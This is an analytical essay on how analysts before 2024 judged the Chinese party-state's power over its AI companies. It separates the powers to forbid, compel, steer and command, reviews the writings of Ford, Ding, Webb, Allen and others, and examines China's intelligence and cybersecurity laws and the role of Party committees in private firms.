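# How analysts before 2024 judged Beijing's control over Chinese AI companies

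## Which firms and which parts of the Chinese state were analysts writing about?

In July 2017 the Chinese government announced that it wanted China to lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) by 2030. Over the next six years officials, think tanks and academics, many of them in the United States and Britain, wrote a great deal about an AI race between China and the United States. Private companies had built most of China's best-known AI products, so much of this writing depended on a judgement about how far Beijing could direct those companies. Some analysts thought it could do so more or less at will. Others saw many ministries, provinces and firms with interests of their own.

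In this literature, "Beijing" usually means the Chinese Communist Party and the government it leads, treated as one system of rule called the party-state. The word therefore covers bodies that have different responsibilities and report to different leaders.

### The Party and the government

The Party stands above the government at every level, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *China's Political System in Charts* (2021), a guide for members of the US Congress. In a province, for example, the Party secretary outranks the governor, who also serves as a deputy secretary of the provincial Party committee. In each ministry, a small Party group, usually headed by the minister, makes the major decisions. The Party's Organization Department fills posts across the system, including those in state-owned companies and universities, so ambitious officials have good reason to follow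 the Party line.

The Politburo Standing Committee is at the top of the Party hierarchy. It is a seven-man body led by Xi Jinping, who has led the Party since 2012. This structure has changed little since analysts began writing about the AI race. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) describes the same hierarchy in a Party that now has 100.3 million members, about 7% of the population.

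The State Council is the government's cabinet, headed by the premier. It carries out Party policy, oversees the ministries and issues its own regulations. One of its ministries, the Ministry of Science and Technology, led on AI at first, setting up advisory committees and channelling resources into research and applications, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a history from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

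From about 2020 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, mattered more. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces it to an office the State Council created in 2011, as part of the propaganda system, to manage online content. Since 2018 it has been a single institution with both a Party name and a government name, and it belongs to the Party's Central Committee, not to the State Council. Laws passed between 2016 and 2021 widened its reach from online content to cybersecurity, data exports and personal information. It publishes neither its budget nor a full account of its internal structure. It wrote China's rules on recommendation algorithms and on deepfakes. In April 2023 it proposed strict rules for generative AI, but the final version that July was milder, after Chinese scholars objected in print and Baidu and other companies lobbied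 quietly, as Singer and Sheehan recount.

Below the central government, mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments, followed by cities, counties and nearly 39,000 townships. Some provincial leaders are powerful national figures. In 2021, six provincial-level Party secretaries sat on the Politburo. Provinces and cities competed with one another, writing AI strategies, building research parks and offering subsidies. The part of the state that a start-up dealt with when looking for cheap premises could easily be the city government.

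The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, sits outside this chain. It has about two million active personnel and owes its loyalty to the Party, not to the country or the cabinet. Xi commands it through the Party's Central Military Commission. If a general wanted something from an AI company, neither the general nor the science ministry had authority over the other, because their lines of command met only near the top of the Party.

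### The firms

Analysts before 2024 wrote repeatedly about seven companies. The party-state did not hold a majority of shares in any of them, and foreigners held large stakes in several.

| Firm | Known for | Ownership, 2017–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Search, self-driving cars, the Ernie chatbot | Nasdaq listing; founder Robin Li held most of the votes |
| Alibaba | Online shopping, cloud computing | New York listing, later also Hong Kong; Japan's SoftBank was the largest shareholder for most of the period |
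| Tencent | The WeChat messaging app, games | Hong Kong listing; the South African group Naspers was the largest shareholder |
| ByteDance | TikTok and its Chinese sister app, Douyin | Unlisted; mostly foreign and other institutional investors, with control in the founder's hands |
| Huawei | Telecoms equipment, phones, AI chips | Unlisted; by its own account, its employees own it |
| iFlytek | Speech recognition | Shenzhen listing; state-owned China Mobile held roughly a tenth |
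| SenseTime | Facial recognition | Hong Kong listing from December 2021; SoftBank and Alibaba were large shareholders |

ByteDance shows how complicated the last column can get. Its shareholders at the time were roughly 60% global institutional investors, 20% founders and 20% employees, according to Chew (2023), in *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on Energy and Commerce*. Shou Chew was TikTok's chief executive and was trying to prevent an American ban, so he had a strong reason to stress the foreign money, but that money was real. Reale and Bingham (2020), in *Who Really Owns ByteDance?*, went through the company's funding rounds and found Susquehanna, KKR, General Atlantic and SoftBank among the investors, along with the Hong Kong investment arm of China Construction Bank, a big Chinese state bank. Three of the five directors Chew named came from American investment firms.

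Owning shares in ByteDance's parent company did not mean owning its Chinese business. China restricts foreign investment in internet companies, so ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, held most of the shares in the company registered in China and set up others in Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands to take in foreign capital. Chinese internet firms commonly link their Chinese and offshore companies through contracts under which the Chinese company keeps the licences and passes its profits to the offshore one. Zhang no longer holds an executive title or a board seat, but his super-voting shares still give him control, as Osawa and Huang (2025) reported for the news site The Information.

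Tencent had a similar mixture. It is a Cayman Islands company, and its founder, Ma Huateng, was both chairman and chief executive. Two of the nine directors listed in Tencent's *Annual Report 2020*, Koos Bekker and Charles Searle, came from Naspers, which then owned close to a third of the shares. Huawei is the hardest to classify. A trade union committee holds nearly all of its shares on behalf of employees, and the scholars Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke argued in 2019 that this is not employee ownership in any ordinary sense.

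Ownership is weaker evidence of who controls a company than Chew implied, if the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission was right in *The Chinese Government's Evolving Control of the Nonstate Sector* (2021). The commission, which advises Congress, pointed out that Chinese law gives the state special rights in any company where it holds shares, however few, and that the Party can also work through channels that don't involve shares. Majority foreign ownership could not keep regulators or police away from a company's staff and servers in China, though their access does not show that they ran the company.

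### The 2017 AI plan

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan, released on 20 July 2017, drew more foreign attention to these firms than any other document. DigiChina published an English version, *Full Translation* (2017), within two weeks. The State Council set goals in three stages, each with a target for the size of the "core" AI industry and a larger target for related industries.

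| By | Goal | Core industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Be the world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

A trillion yuan was then worth about 150 billion US dollars. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, compared the 2020 target with a market-research estimate for 2017 and concluded that the core industry would have to grow tenfold in three years, more than doubling every year. After 2020, the targets imply growth of only about 20% a year. Ding also noted that the line between "core" and "related" is unclear, which leaves officials some room in deciding whether they have met a target. Because the targets measure sales, a country could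 reach 150 billion yuan by selling many face-recognition cameras and still trail in research.

The plan could support quite different views of the Chinese system. It praised the socialist system's capacity to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings" and called for military and civilian researchers to share their results. But under the heading "Market-Dominant", it left the choice of technical approach to companies and made government responsible for planning, guidance, policy support and regulation. It also listed basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips among the things China lacked.

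Chinese AI policy began before the plan. In February 2017 the central government added AI to its list of scientific megaprojects, and a month before the plan the city of Tianjin announced a fund of 5 billion US dollars for the AI industry. In Ding's reading, the State Council made an existing priority formal and unmistakable in July. The science ministry then named several of the private firms above to an AI "national team".

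### The analysts

Analysts had different jobs, which shaped the questions they asked. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission exists to warn Congress about the security side of economic ties with China. Its 2021 chapter urges Congress to make listed American companies with facilities in China report whether they have Party committees in their operations. Given its task, the commission naturally asked what Beijing could do to a company if it chose, as did the Pentagon and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, chaired from 2018 to 2021. The question is reasonable, but the answer does not show what Beijing did day to day.

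China specialists paid more attention to day-to-day activity. The translators of the AI plan were Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, Graham Webster of Yale, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Elsa Kania, who studied the Chinese military's use of AI. In a companion analysis, DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017), they described a rush of private promotion and investment alongside the new official interest, with start-ups courting investors and Shanghai metro advertisements offering English lessons taught by AI. Legal scholars such as Curtis Milhaupt and Li-Wen Lin studied the narrower question of what rights the state has inside a Chinese company. Think tanks such as Carnegie and, from 2019, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology employed people who read Chinese sources and also briefed officials.

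AI strategy researchers, by contrast, wanted to know how governments and laboratories should prepare for very powerful AI, and China mattered to them as the most likely rival to the United States. Many had ties to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford that closed in 2024. Jeffrey Ding wrote his 2018 report there and thanked Allan Dafoe, Miles Brundage, Ben Garfinkel and Helen Toner, all later well known in AI governance, for their comments. He also thanked Kania, so the two circles were in contact. Ding disputed four "myths", including the idea that China's approach is "top-down and monolithic". He argued that the central government guides, while agencies, companies, university labs and local governments pursue their own interests.

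### Four kinds of power

Analysts who disagreed about whether Beijing "controlled" its AI firms were often talking about different powers. Four of these need to be distinguished, and a city government's powers over a restaurant can illustrate them.

To **forbid** is to stop or punish conduct. A health inspector finds rats and closes the kitchen.

To **compel** is to extract a specific service. After a robbery next door, the police require the owner to hand over the camera footage.

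To **steer** is to shift effort with incentives. For example, a city might offer a year's free rent to anyone who opens a restaurant in a run-down district, and restaurant owners can accept or decline.

To **command** AI companies, the state would have to run their work as one project, deciding what they make, assigning their staff and directing them all toward the same goal.

A city government that can easily close restaurants may be bad at running one, because different kinds of control require different abilities. To forbid something, officials only need to notice it and have a penalty available. To compel a firm to hand something over, they must also know what the firm has and recognise it when it arrives. To steer a firm, they need money and a fair guess at what its owners want. To command one, they need to understand the work about as well as the people doing it, and keep up as it changes.

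In July 2021, two days after Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, had raised 4.4 billion US dollars on the New York stock exchange, the Cyberspace Administration opened a security review and stopped it from registering new users. The regulator soon ordered Chinese app stores to remove Didi's apps, and a year later it fined the company 1.2 billion dollars. This is very strong evidence that Beijing could stop companies from doing things, but it has almost no bearing on whether the same regulator could have put Didi's engineers to work on a national AI project and got good work out of them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which wrote that "any entity may be compelled" to serve the government's interest, conceded in the same chapter that the state's power to direct firms often exceeds what it knows about them. It would also be a mistake to infer from poor steering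 that the state can't compel firms, since the police can still demand a company's database even if the province wastes its AI subsidies.

These powers are connected, because a regulator that can close a company can use that threat to get other things. Executives who watched Didi lose half its market value probably understood this. Such threats work best when an official can name what he wants and check that he got it, such as a file, a deleted post or a board seat. Research is harder to extract this way, because an official looking at a failed experiment cannot easily tell whether the engineers were deliberately working slowly or the problem was hard.

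## Did analysts assume that Beijing could direct its AI firms at will?

Some did, but the author of the best-known official American statement of the view argued only that Beijing could compel a Chinese company to meet a specific request, such as one for its users' data. A futurist, in a popular book, and a founder of an American AI company, who was asking for government money, claimed that Beijing commanded its companies' AI work as a single project. Several other authors called China's effort "unified" or "centrally directed" without explaining which of these two powers they meant.

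### Ford's argument that the firms cannot refuse

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts American business with the companies on it. Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state for international security and nonproliferation, spoke to officials from friendly governments that September at a conference on sensitive technology. His bureau had nominated Huawei for the list. Some people saw the listing as another move in the trade dispute with China, and Ford wanted to persuade them that it was about security.

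In *Huawei and its Siblings, the Chinese Tech Giants*, Ford (2019) began by claiming that such firms are "in key ways not genuinely private companies". He then described the means of control. The Party sets up cells in a company's workforce and management, a practice that had spread under Xi Jinping and had reached foreign-owned companies. Officials can also use many other pressures and incentives. Broadly worded laws, including the National Intelligence Law and the laws on national security, counter-terrorism and cybersecurity, require companies to cooperate with the state. According to Ford, the security services do not hesitate to use these powers, and a company that objects has nowhere to appeal because the Party runs the courts.

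Much of Ford's argument depends on the courts, since many democracies also have broad security laws. He said that if the American government asked Google or Facebook for all their user information, lawsuits would almost certainly follow, whereas a Chinese company could only say yes. He concluded that "when push comes to shove", when Party authorities really want something, China's private technology giants will almost certainly act like state-owned enterprises.

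He added the qualification that such help "may not necessarily occur routinely", but he presumed that it would occur whenever the Party found it useful. His examples of what the Party might ask for were access to foreign technology or networks, information about business partners, and the profiles and locations of foreign users of Chinese apps. A company already has these things and can hand them over without a Party official designing a research programme or deciding which engineers should work on it.

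Ford had better evidence of cooperation than of compulsion. He described Huawei's partnerships with the army and the Ministry of State Security. He also cited police in Wujiang, in eastern China, who had apparently used a Huawei handheld terminal to check more than 450,000 people since 2016. But companies in many countries sell equipment to the police for profit. A company that gave way after refusing a demand would be much stronger evidence of compulsion. Ford granted that American firms also equip their own armed forces, but he thought China was different because its strategy and law push companies to acquire technology abroad and divert it to the military. Lawyers dispute how far the laws he cited reach.

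In places he went beyond the claim that Beijing could compel the firms. He called them "instruments of China's geopolitical strategy" and pointed to large, long-term loans from state banks, which helped companies such as Huawei undercut their competitors abroad. The loans are an example of steering, since Huawei presumably wanted foreign customers anyway and cheap credit made them easier to win.

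### "Unified" and "centrally directed"

The Congressional Research Service gave members of Congress a more sweeping description in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019). Daniel Hoadley, an Air Force fellow, wrote the original version, and an update by the analyst Kelley Sayler came out two months after Ford's speech. Hoadley and Sayler wrote that "few boundaries" exist between Chinese companies, university laboratories, the military and the central government, and that the government could therefore guide AI priorities directly and obtain technology that companies had ostensibly developed for civilian use. Taken literally, this describes powers to steer and to compel, but a reader told that there are few boundaries and that the effort is "centrally directed" could easily conclude that Beijing commanded the companies.

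In a much-quoted sentence, the same Congressional Research Service report said that "most analysts" viewed China's "unified, whole-of-government effort" as a distinct advantage over the United States. *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Zeng 2020), a critique of the top-down picture, quoted only that part of the sentence. The rest of it said that many analysts also saw shortcomings. Some thought that Beijing managed its research money inefficiently, that favoured institutions got too much of it, that the system was often corrupt, and that the government might pay for more than the market could absorb.

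The report's footnotes give little support for a statement about most analysts. For the contrast between the Chinese and American systems, it relies on Elsa Kania's 2017 study of the Chinese military's plans for AI. For the links between companies and the army, it cites Kania again and a paper by Yujia He for the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. That paper, which is also the source for the claims about inefficiency and corruption, is dated June 2017, a month before the State Council released its AI plan. Both researchers knew the subject well, but their work from 2017 provided most of the support for the account of expert opinion available to Congress in late 2019.

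In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans", as quoted in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The commission presented China's leading technology companies as national champions that served priorities set by the state, which implies that the state steered them a good deal. But its warning doesn't require a firm view about who controls the companies, and much of what it proposed, such as a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, would make sense whoever controlled them. Its call for closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, however, is more urgent if the Chinese army already has such ties.

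Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, asked in a 2019 essay whether China was beating America to AI supremacy. Zeng cites him among the writers who saw China's AI plans as a new field of geopolitical competition. Asking which country is ahead encourages readers to treat China as one decision-maker with one goal, and to count every Chinese company as part of it, though it doesn't commit anyone to a theory of how Beijing manages Baidu. Allison had himself warned against this kind of thinking in his classic 1971 book on the Cuban missile crisis, which criticizes explaining what a government does as if the government were a single rational person.

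### Allen, Lee and the use of incentives

Gregory Allen made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met diplomats, military researchers and company executives. He set out his conclusions in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He wrote that essentially all major Chinese technology firms cooperate extensively with the army and the security services, and that the law requires them to. Ford made the same claim seven months later, but Allen added that the government "also has powerful non-coercive tools to incentivize cooperation".

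Allen's main example was SenseTime, a facial-recognition company that the government had named as one of its AI "champions". SenseTime's executives told him that the title gave them a privileged role in setting technical standards, and they took it as an assurance that state-owned enterprises would stay out of their market. Allen thought the champions cooperated extensively with the security services in return. This looks more like a bargain than a system of orders, since a government that could simply order SenseTime to cooperate would have less reason to protect it. SenseTime's executives had an interest in describing a comfortable arrangement to an American visitor, but Allen also heard from several executives who felt much more oversight and pressure from the central government than before.

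Allen was cautious about generalising, noting that China's leadership is a large group with varied views and that regional governments are mainly responsible for carrying out national technology plans. He also thought that prevailing American commentary was far from accurate. Zeng is therefore a little unfair to cite him alongside Allison as a source of anxiety about the AI race, although Allen did take the competition seriously.

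Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had earlier run Google's business in China, gave the government a smaller part. The heroes of his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* are entrepreneurs who survived a brutally competitive home market. CNAS reported his argument that China's missing institutions had created openings for them. For instance, there were no easy credit checks, so start-ups found ways to do the job with AI. Officials in the book steer the industry fairly loosely, mainly through subsidies, cheap offices and encouragement. Lee accepted that they would waste some of the money and thought the results could justify it. He invested in Chinese AI start-ups, so he had reason to think well of their founders. Zeng nonetheless puts him among those who described China's approach as top-down.

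### Webb's claim of a coordinated push

Amy Webb, a futurist who taught at New York University's business school, came closest to saying in print that Beijing commanded its AI companies. In *The Big Nine*, published in March 2019, she argued that nine companies would shape the future of AI, six of them American and three Chinese (Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent). She wrote that market forces and consumerism drove the American companies, while China's work on AI was part of a "coordinated attempt to create a new world order" under Xi. In her view, the three Chinese companies had to do what Beijing wanted, even though they had private shareholders.

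Readers interpreted Webb's book differently. In *Nine companies are steering the future of artificial intelligence*, a Science News reviewer summarised it as saying that the three companies serve the will of the Chinese government. In *Why You Should Be Concerned About China's Gains in Artificial Intelligence*, a Fortune column, Vanian (2019) relayed the milder point that government money and friendly policies had given the companies a big boost. Webb's language could support either reading, that the government commanded the companies or that it steered them. *China and the AI Edge*, an excerpt from the book, looked at how the three companies were working with the government. That cooperation is real, but it fits both readings. Xi's speeches and the national AI plan show what China's leaders wanted, but they do not show that Tencent's managers organised their research around it.

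### Ding's objection

Jeffrey Ding's report came out a year before Webb's book, and Allen had read it and thanked him. The second of the four myths Ding disputed was that China's approach to AI is top-down and monolithic. He began his argument against it with the government itself.

In 2016 a three-year plan for AI gave responsibility for developing the industry to the four bodies that published it: the economic planning commission, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. The State Council's plan of July 2017 put an implementation office under the science ministry and did not mention the other three. That December the industry ministry published its own action plan. When the implementation office was set up, 15 government offices shared the work. Ding read this as a struggle between agencies for control of AI policy, and he could point to an earlier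 dispute over control. In 2004 prominent Chinese scientists attacked a draft national science plan in the journal *Nature* because they thought it gave bureaucrats too much control over research.

Ding also compared government and company funding. He cited an estimate that government-backed investment funds had put more than US$1 billion into Chinese start-ups. In October 2017, Alibaba alone announced that it would invest US$15 billion in AI-related research. The two figures measure different things, and companies do not always spend what they announce. But a company with that much money of its own has less need for a ministry's grants, which gives the ministry less leverage over it.

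Ding also thought the central government mattered. In the same report he wrote that Beijing actively picks winners, that more than 35 technology companies had recently set up Party committees, and that regulators were considering taking small shareholdings that would give them board seats. He thought the State Council's directives "strongly guide" universities, research institutes and private firms, and he described China's support for AI as a "whole-of-society" push. Zeng agreed with Ding that the top-down picture was wrong, but these passages help explain why he lists Ding with Kania and Sayler among those who described a unified, whole-of-nation effort. A few paragraphs later Zeng relies on Ding for evidence that provinces had made AI plans before Beijing did, so the same report supplied evidence to both sides of the debate.

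Ding discussed companies more explicitly the following year in a Future of Life Institute interview, *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019). In the terms used here, he believed that Beijing could forbid and steer them but doubted that it could command them. He thought it was "probably fair to say" that the companies' own leaders made most of the daily and long-term decisions, because it is "very hard to micromanage these billion dollar giants". But he also described how the government had banned several games, including one of Tencent's, and damaged the company's revenue and share price. He said an American government would find that very difficult.

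He saw the state taking a more active role in surveillance, where provincial police bureaus bought systems and worked with companies on the hardware, data and research. A customer with a large budget can shape what a supplier develops without giving it commands. Analysts may have disagreed partly because they studied different industries, since one who studied facial recognition would have found the state involved at every stage, unlike one who studied online shopping.

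His evidence on the ministries is stronger than his evidence on the companies. He admitted in the interview that he did not know much about how Party committees and state shareholdings worked in practice, so his remark about micromanaging is an informed guess. It also does not contradict Ford, because some ministries can fight over the AI budget while another demands a company's data and gets it.

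Ding's view reached much the same audience as Webb's. In July 2019, three months after his Fortune column about her book, Vanian interviewed Ding for the same magazine. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) presented Ding as a dissenter from the conventional wisdom that China was close to leading the world in AI. Ding warned that misinformation about China could push the United States into misguided policies. He had recently made his case to some American policymakers when he testified at a congressional hearing on China's pursuit of AI.

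In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview published in June 2023, Ding was asked whether China had become more centralised. He said the evidence was mixed. A recent reform had given the science ministry a more senior role in guiding national policy, but had also stopped it from managing large research grants, which could give scientists more say. He added that China's leading company laboratories, such as Alibaba's DAMO Academy, had to meet commercial targets, which left them less free than OpenAI or DeepMind to pursue research with no obvious product. Laboratories under state command would presumably have had different targets.

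### AI strategy writers

Researchers who worried about very powerful AI had less to say about Chinese politics, and many of them thought about races in the abstract. In the interview with Ding, the host, Lucas Perry, described a common idea among people working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The idea is that competitors in a race have an incentive to cut corners on safety to be first. This applies to any set of competitors, and Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman simply call them "teams" in the best-known formal model of such a race.

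Writers often switched without comment from treating companies as the competing teams to treating "China" as one of them, which requires a judgment about how much control Beijing has over its companies. Posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites that hosted much of this discussion between 2018 and 2023, regularly referred to China as a single competitor, though some contributors who knew the country objected. Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for AI governance, which influenced many people entering the field, consists largely of open questions. Ding did the work on China at Dafoe's centre in Oxford.

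Perry's questions give an idea of what people in these circles wondered about. He asked whether the Chinese government was unified enough to regulate AI faster than the American government could, and whether it was buying shares in companies to influence their decisions. When Ding said that the government was short of technical talent, Perry was surprised, because he had thought that many Chinese officials had engineering degrees. Ding agreed that they did, but he meant that the state employed few people with experience at leading technology companies, which made it hard to write good rules for those companies. Perry's questions were open and did not assume that Beijing was in control, but the interview also suggests that in 2019 a well-informed person in AI safety could still be learning the basic facts.

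### The "AGI Manhattan Project"

In 2017 Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person can. The comparison clearly assumed that Beijing could direct AI development, because the US government chose the goal, hired the scientists and ran the laboratories in the original Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Altman told them that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government funding to keep up, according to the New Yorker, whose reporting Transformer summarised. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

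The claim could have been true even though an official thought little of it and it was made by someone seeking money. But no Chinese project of this kind has come to light since. The State Council's plan, published that same year, left the choice of technical approach to companies. Transformer also points out that, as of 2026, Beijing had made no concerted effort to centralise control of the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. This is good evidence about recent years but weaker evidence about 2017, when even the most ambitious AI research used far less computing power and a government could have paid for it without reorganising an industry.

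Some researchers think the entire story of a Chinese race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, came from the American side. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes one of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He also worked on a paper about the subject with the person who wrote the Transformer article, so the two are not independent sources. His conclusion is about what China was trying to do, so even if he is right, Ford could still be right that Tencent would have to hand over its data.

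### The positions compared

The third column gives the power that each author's words support, which in several cases is less than the tone suggests.

| Author | Date | Power credited to Beijing | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 2017 | Command | None made public |
| Ding | 2018–2019 | Forbid and steer; doubted command | Rivalry between ministries; companies' own plans and money; the ban on games |
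| Lee | 2018 | Steer | Experience as an investor; local subsidies |
| Allen, for CNAS | February 2019 | Compel and steer | The National Intelligence Law; conversations with officials and executives |
| Webb | March 2019 | Command, though some passages describe only steering | Official plans and speeches; government support for three companies |
| Ford | September 2019 | Compel, when the Party cares enough | Party cells, laws and courts; Huawei's work for the police and army |
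| Congressional Research Service | November 2019 | Steer and compel; "unified" hints at command | Mainly 2017 studies by Kania and He |
| Allison | 2019 | Not specified | Comparison of the two countries' strength in AI |
| National Security Commission on AI | 2021 | Steer | China's plans, resources and national champions |

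## Can a Chinese technology firm refuse the party-state?

Ford was right that a Chinese company has almost no legal way to refuse when the police or the intelligence services want something it holds, such as a customer's messages. But he relied a good deal on statutes that are vaguer than his speech implied, and several legal scholars think companies comply for reasons that have little to do with statutes. Companies have also stalled when financial officials requested valuable data, at least once for about two years.

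### What the laws require

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, passed the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* in June 2017, about three weeks before the State Council released its AI plan. Western officials most often cite Article 7, which obliges any organisation or citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to require whatever help is necessary. Under Articles 16 and 17, their officers may enter restricted premises, question people, read files and take over vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, though the state must compensate the owners for losses. The agencies belong to the state security ministry, the police and the army, and may operate in China and abroad.

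In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017), Murray Scot Tanner, a specialist in Chinese policing, gave an early version of the reading that Ford later adopted. He thought the drafters had moved from defence to offence. An earlier counterespionage law required companies to help stop foreign spies, and the new law required them to help China's own. The drafters did not define "intelligence" and listed economic development among the interests it should serve, so almost any subject could qualify. Tanner found no explicit right to decline a request and no procedure for suspending an improper one.

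He also compared the final text with a draft from May 2017, which had named "enterprises" among those who must help. The drafters later removed the word, but this did little to exempt companies, because they still count as organisations and an older law already named them. In DigiChina's translation of that law, *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), Article 11 gives enterprises a duty to safeguard national security, and Article 77 obliges organisations to give "necessary support and assistance" to the police, the security services and relevant military bodies.

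For a technology company, the most practical clause is Article 28 of the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in June 2017. In DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018), the article obliges anyone who owns or runs a network to give technical support to police and state security officers who are protecting national security or investigating crimes. A company that refused would first be ordered to comply. If it still refused, or if the case was serious, it faced a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. The maximum, about 75,000 US dollars, was roughly Tencent's revenue per minute in 2017. The managers responsible faced smaller fines.

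The legislature has since amended the law, and CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) translates the version in force since January 2026. The amended law has the same duty in Article 30 and a new clause on the Party's leadership of cybersecurity work. Its chapter on penalties no longer includes a fine for refusing to help, although the Data Security Law of 2021 has a similar fine for companies that refuse official requests for data. The National Intelligence Law has harsher penalties, and anyone who obstructs intelligence work can face up to 15 days' detention or a criminal charge. Tanner pointed out that the drafters never explained whether simply failing to help counts as obstruction.

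Investigators can use these clauses to compel a company to provide a file or an engineer's help with a search, but the clauses contain no procedure for taking over a company's research. The closest provision is Article 65 of the National Security Law, which lets officials impose extra duties on organisations after China has declared a state of emergency, a state of war or a mobilisation.

### Huawei's lawyers and their critics

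American officials read the laws as binding on everyone within China's reach. NCSC (2023), a bulletin from the US government's counterintelligence centre, warned that they might compel even the Chinese employees of American companies to help with intelligence work. Huawei, which had the strongest motive to argue otherwise, gave the US Federal Communications Commission a 37-page opinion from Zhong Lun, a large Chinese law firm, in May 2018. The opinion concluded that Chinese law could not force the company to spy on its customers.

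Yang (2019), in the Financial Times article *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, put the main claims of Zhong Lun's opinion to other lawyers. Zhong Lun had argued that no law empowers officials to demand a backdoor (a hidden way into a network), that the law protects companies' legitimate interests, and that the National Intelligence Law does not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees abroad.

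The text of the law gives Zhong Lun's argument some support. Article 8 requires intelligence agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of organisations, and Article 27 lets anyone report an officer who exceeds his powers. But Lester Ross, a partner at the American firm WilmerHale in Beijing, called the argument about backdoors "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger question of how Huawei did have to cooperate. Wang Congwei, a partner at a Beijing firm, told Yang that Huawei could not refuse. A partner at another Chinese firm, speaking anonymously, said that no company had tried and that China had no "litigation path" for it. Zhong Lun's spokesperson accepted that there was no published precedent, but thought this was normal because such cases were rare.

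The anonymous partner contrasted this with Microsoft, which had won an appeal against the US Justice Department over data stored in Dublin. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to hand over data they held abroad. The right to sue gave Microsoft time and a chance to argue its case in public, but it did not settle who would get such data in future.

Huawei also asked the London firm Clifford Chance to review Zhong Lun's opinion, and Huawei's publicity in Poland described the advice as independent. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* reported that the review contained a disclaimer that nobody should treat it as a legal opinion on Chinese law. The paper also pointed out that Zhong Lun's managing partner was a deputy Party secretary. That position is a reason to check Zhong Lun's reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is wrong.

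Donald Clarke, the law professor who had questioned Huawei's account of its ownership, thought Zhong Lun had misunderstood the problem. He told Reynolds, in *US Legal Expert*, that Chinese courts "are an arm of the state" and are not meant to check it. On this view, Article 8 could contain real safeguards that were still useless to Huawei, because no independent judge would enforce them against the state. He also thought foreign subsidiaries were not safe, because officials can instruct the parent company in China, which can then instruct the subsidiary.

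Huawei commissioned a rebuttal arguing that the company could sue the government under China's Administrative Procedure Law if officials forced it to install spyware. The rebuttal cited a public database with millions of cases in which firms had challenged official acts. Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania also submitted a statement that largely supported Huawei, as Clarke acknowledged in comments reproduced in the blog post *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call*.

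Both sides may be describing Chinese courts accurately. Dan Harris, an American lawyer who advises companies in China, told a hearing in Washington that Chinese courts rule fairly about 90% of the time because the economy needs them to, but not when a case is critical to the Party's power. The South China Morning Post's *China extends global legal reach* reported the 90% figure, which is a practitioner's estimate rather than a count. Still, his account would explain how a company can win a dispute over a permit but have no hope against the Ministry of State Security. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (2023) similarly described the Party as taking full advantage of stable laws when they suit it and departing from them when they don't.

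Jeremy Daum, a lawyer at Yale who founded the translation site China Law Translate, went further in a 2024 essay, *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter*. He thought foreign commentators had read too much into Article 7, and that the Chinese authorities had so many other ways to pressure a company that the article made little difference. If he and Clarke are right, Ford reached the correct conclusion but put too much weight on the statutes, and analysts who thought Beijing gained this power in 2017 dated it too late.

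### Party committees

Ford's other main evidence was the Party cell. Under the Party's constitution, any workplace with three or more full Party members should form a Party organisation, and China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. The organisation's members are company employees. A small group forms a branch, and a large company such as Tencent has a committee with many branches under it.

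A Party committee's powers depend on who owns the company. In a state-owned enterprise, it discusses and decides major questions. In a private company, the Party's constitution gives it the vaguer job of carrying out Party policy, guiding and supervising the company in obeying the law, leading the trade union and promoting the company's healthy development. The committee in a private company has no formal right to choose the chief executive or approve the research budget.

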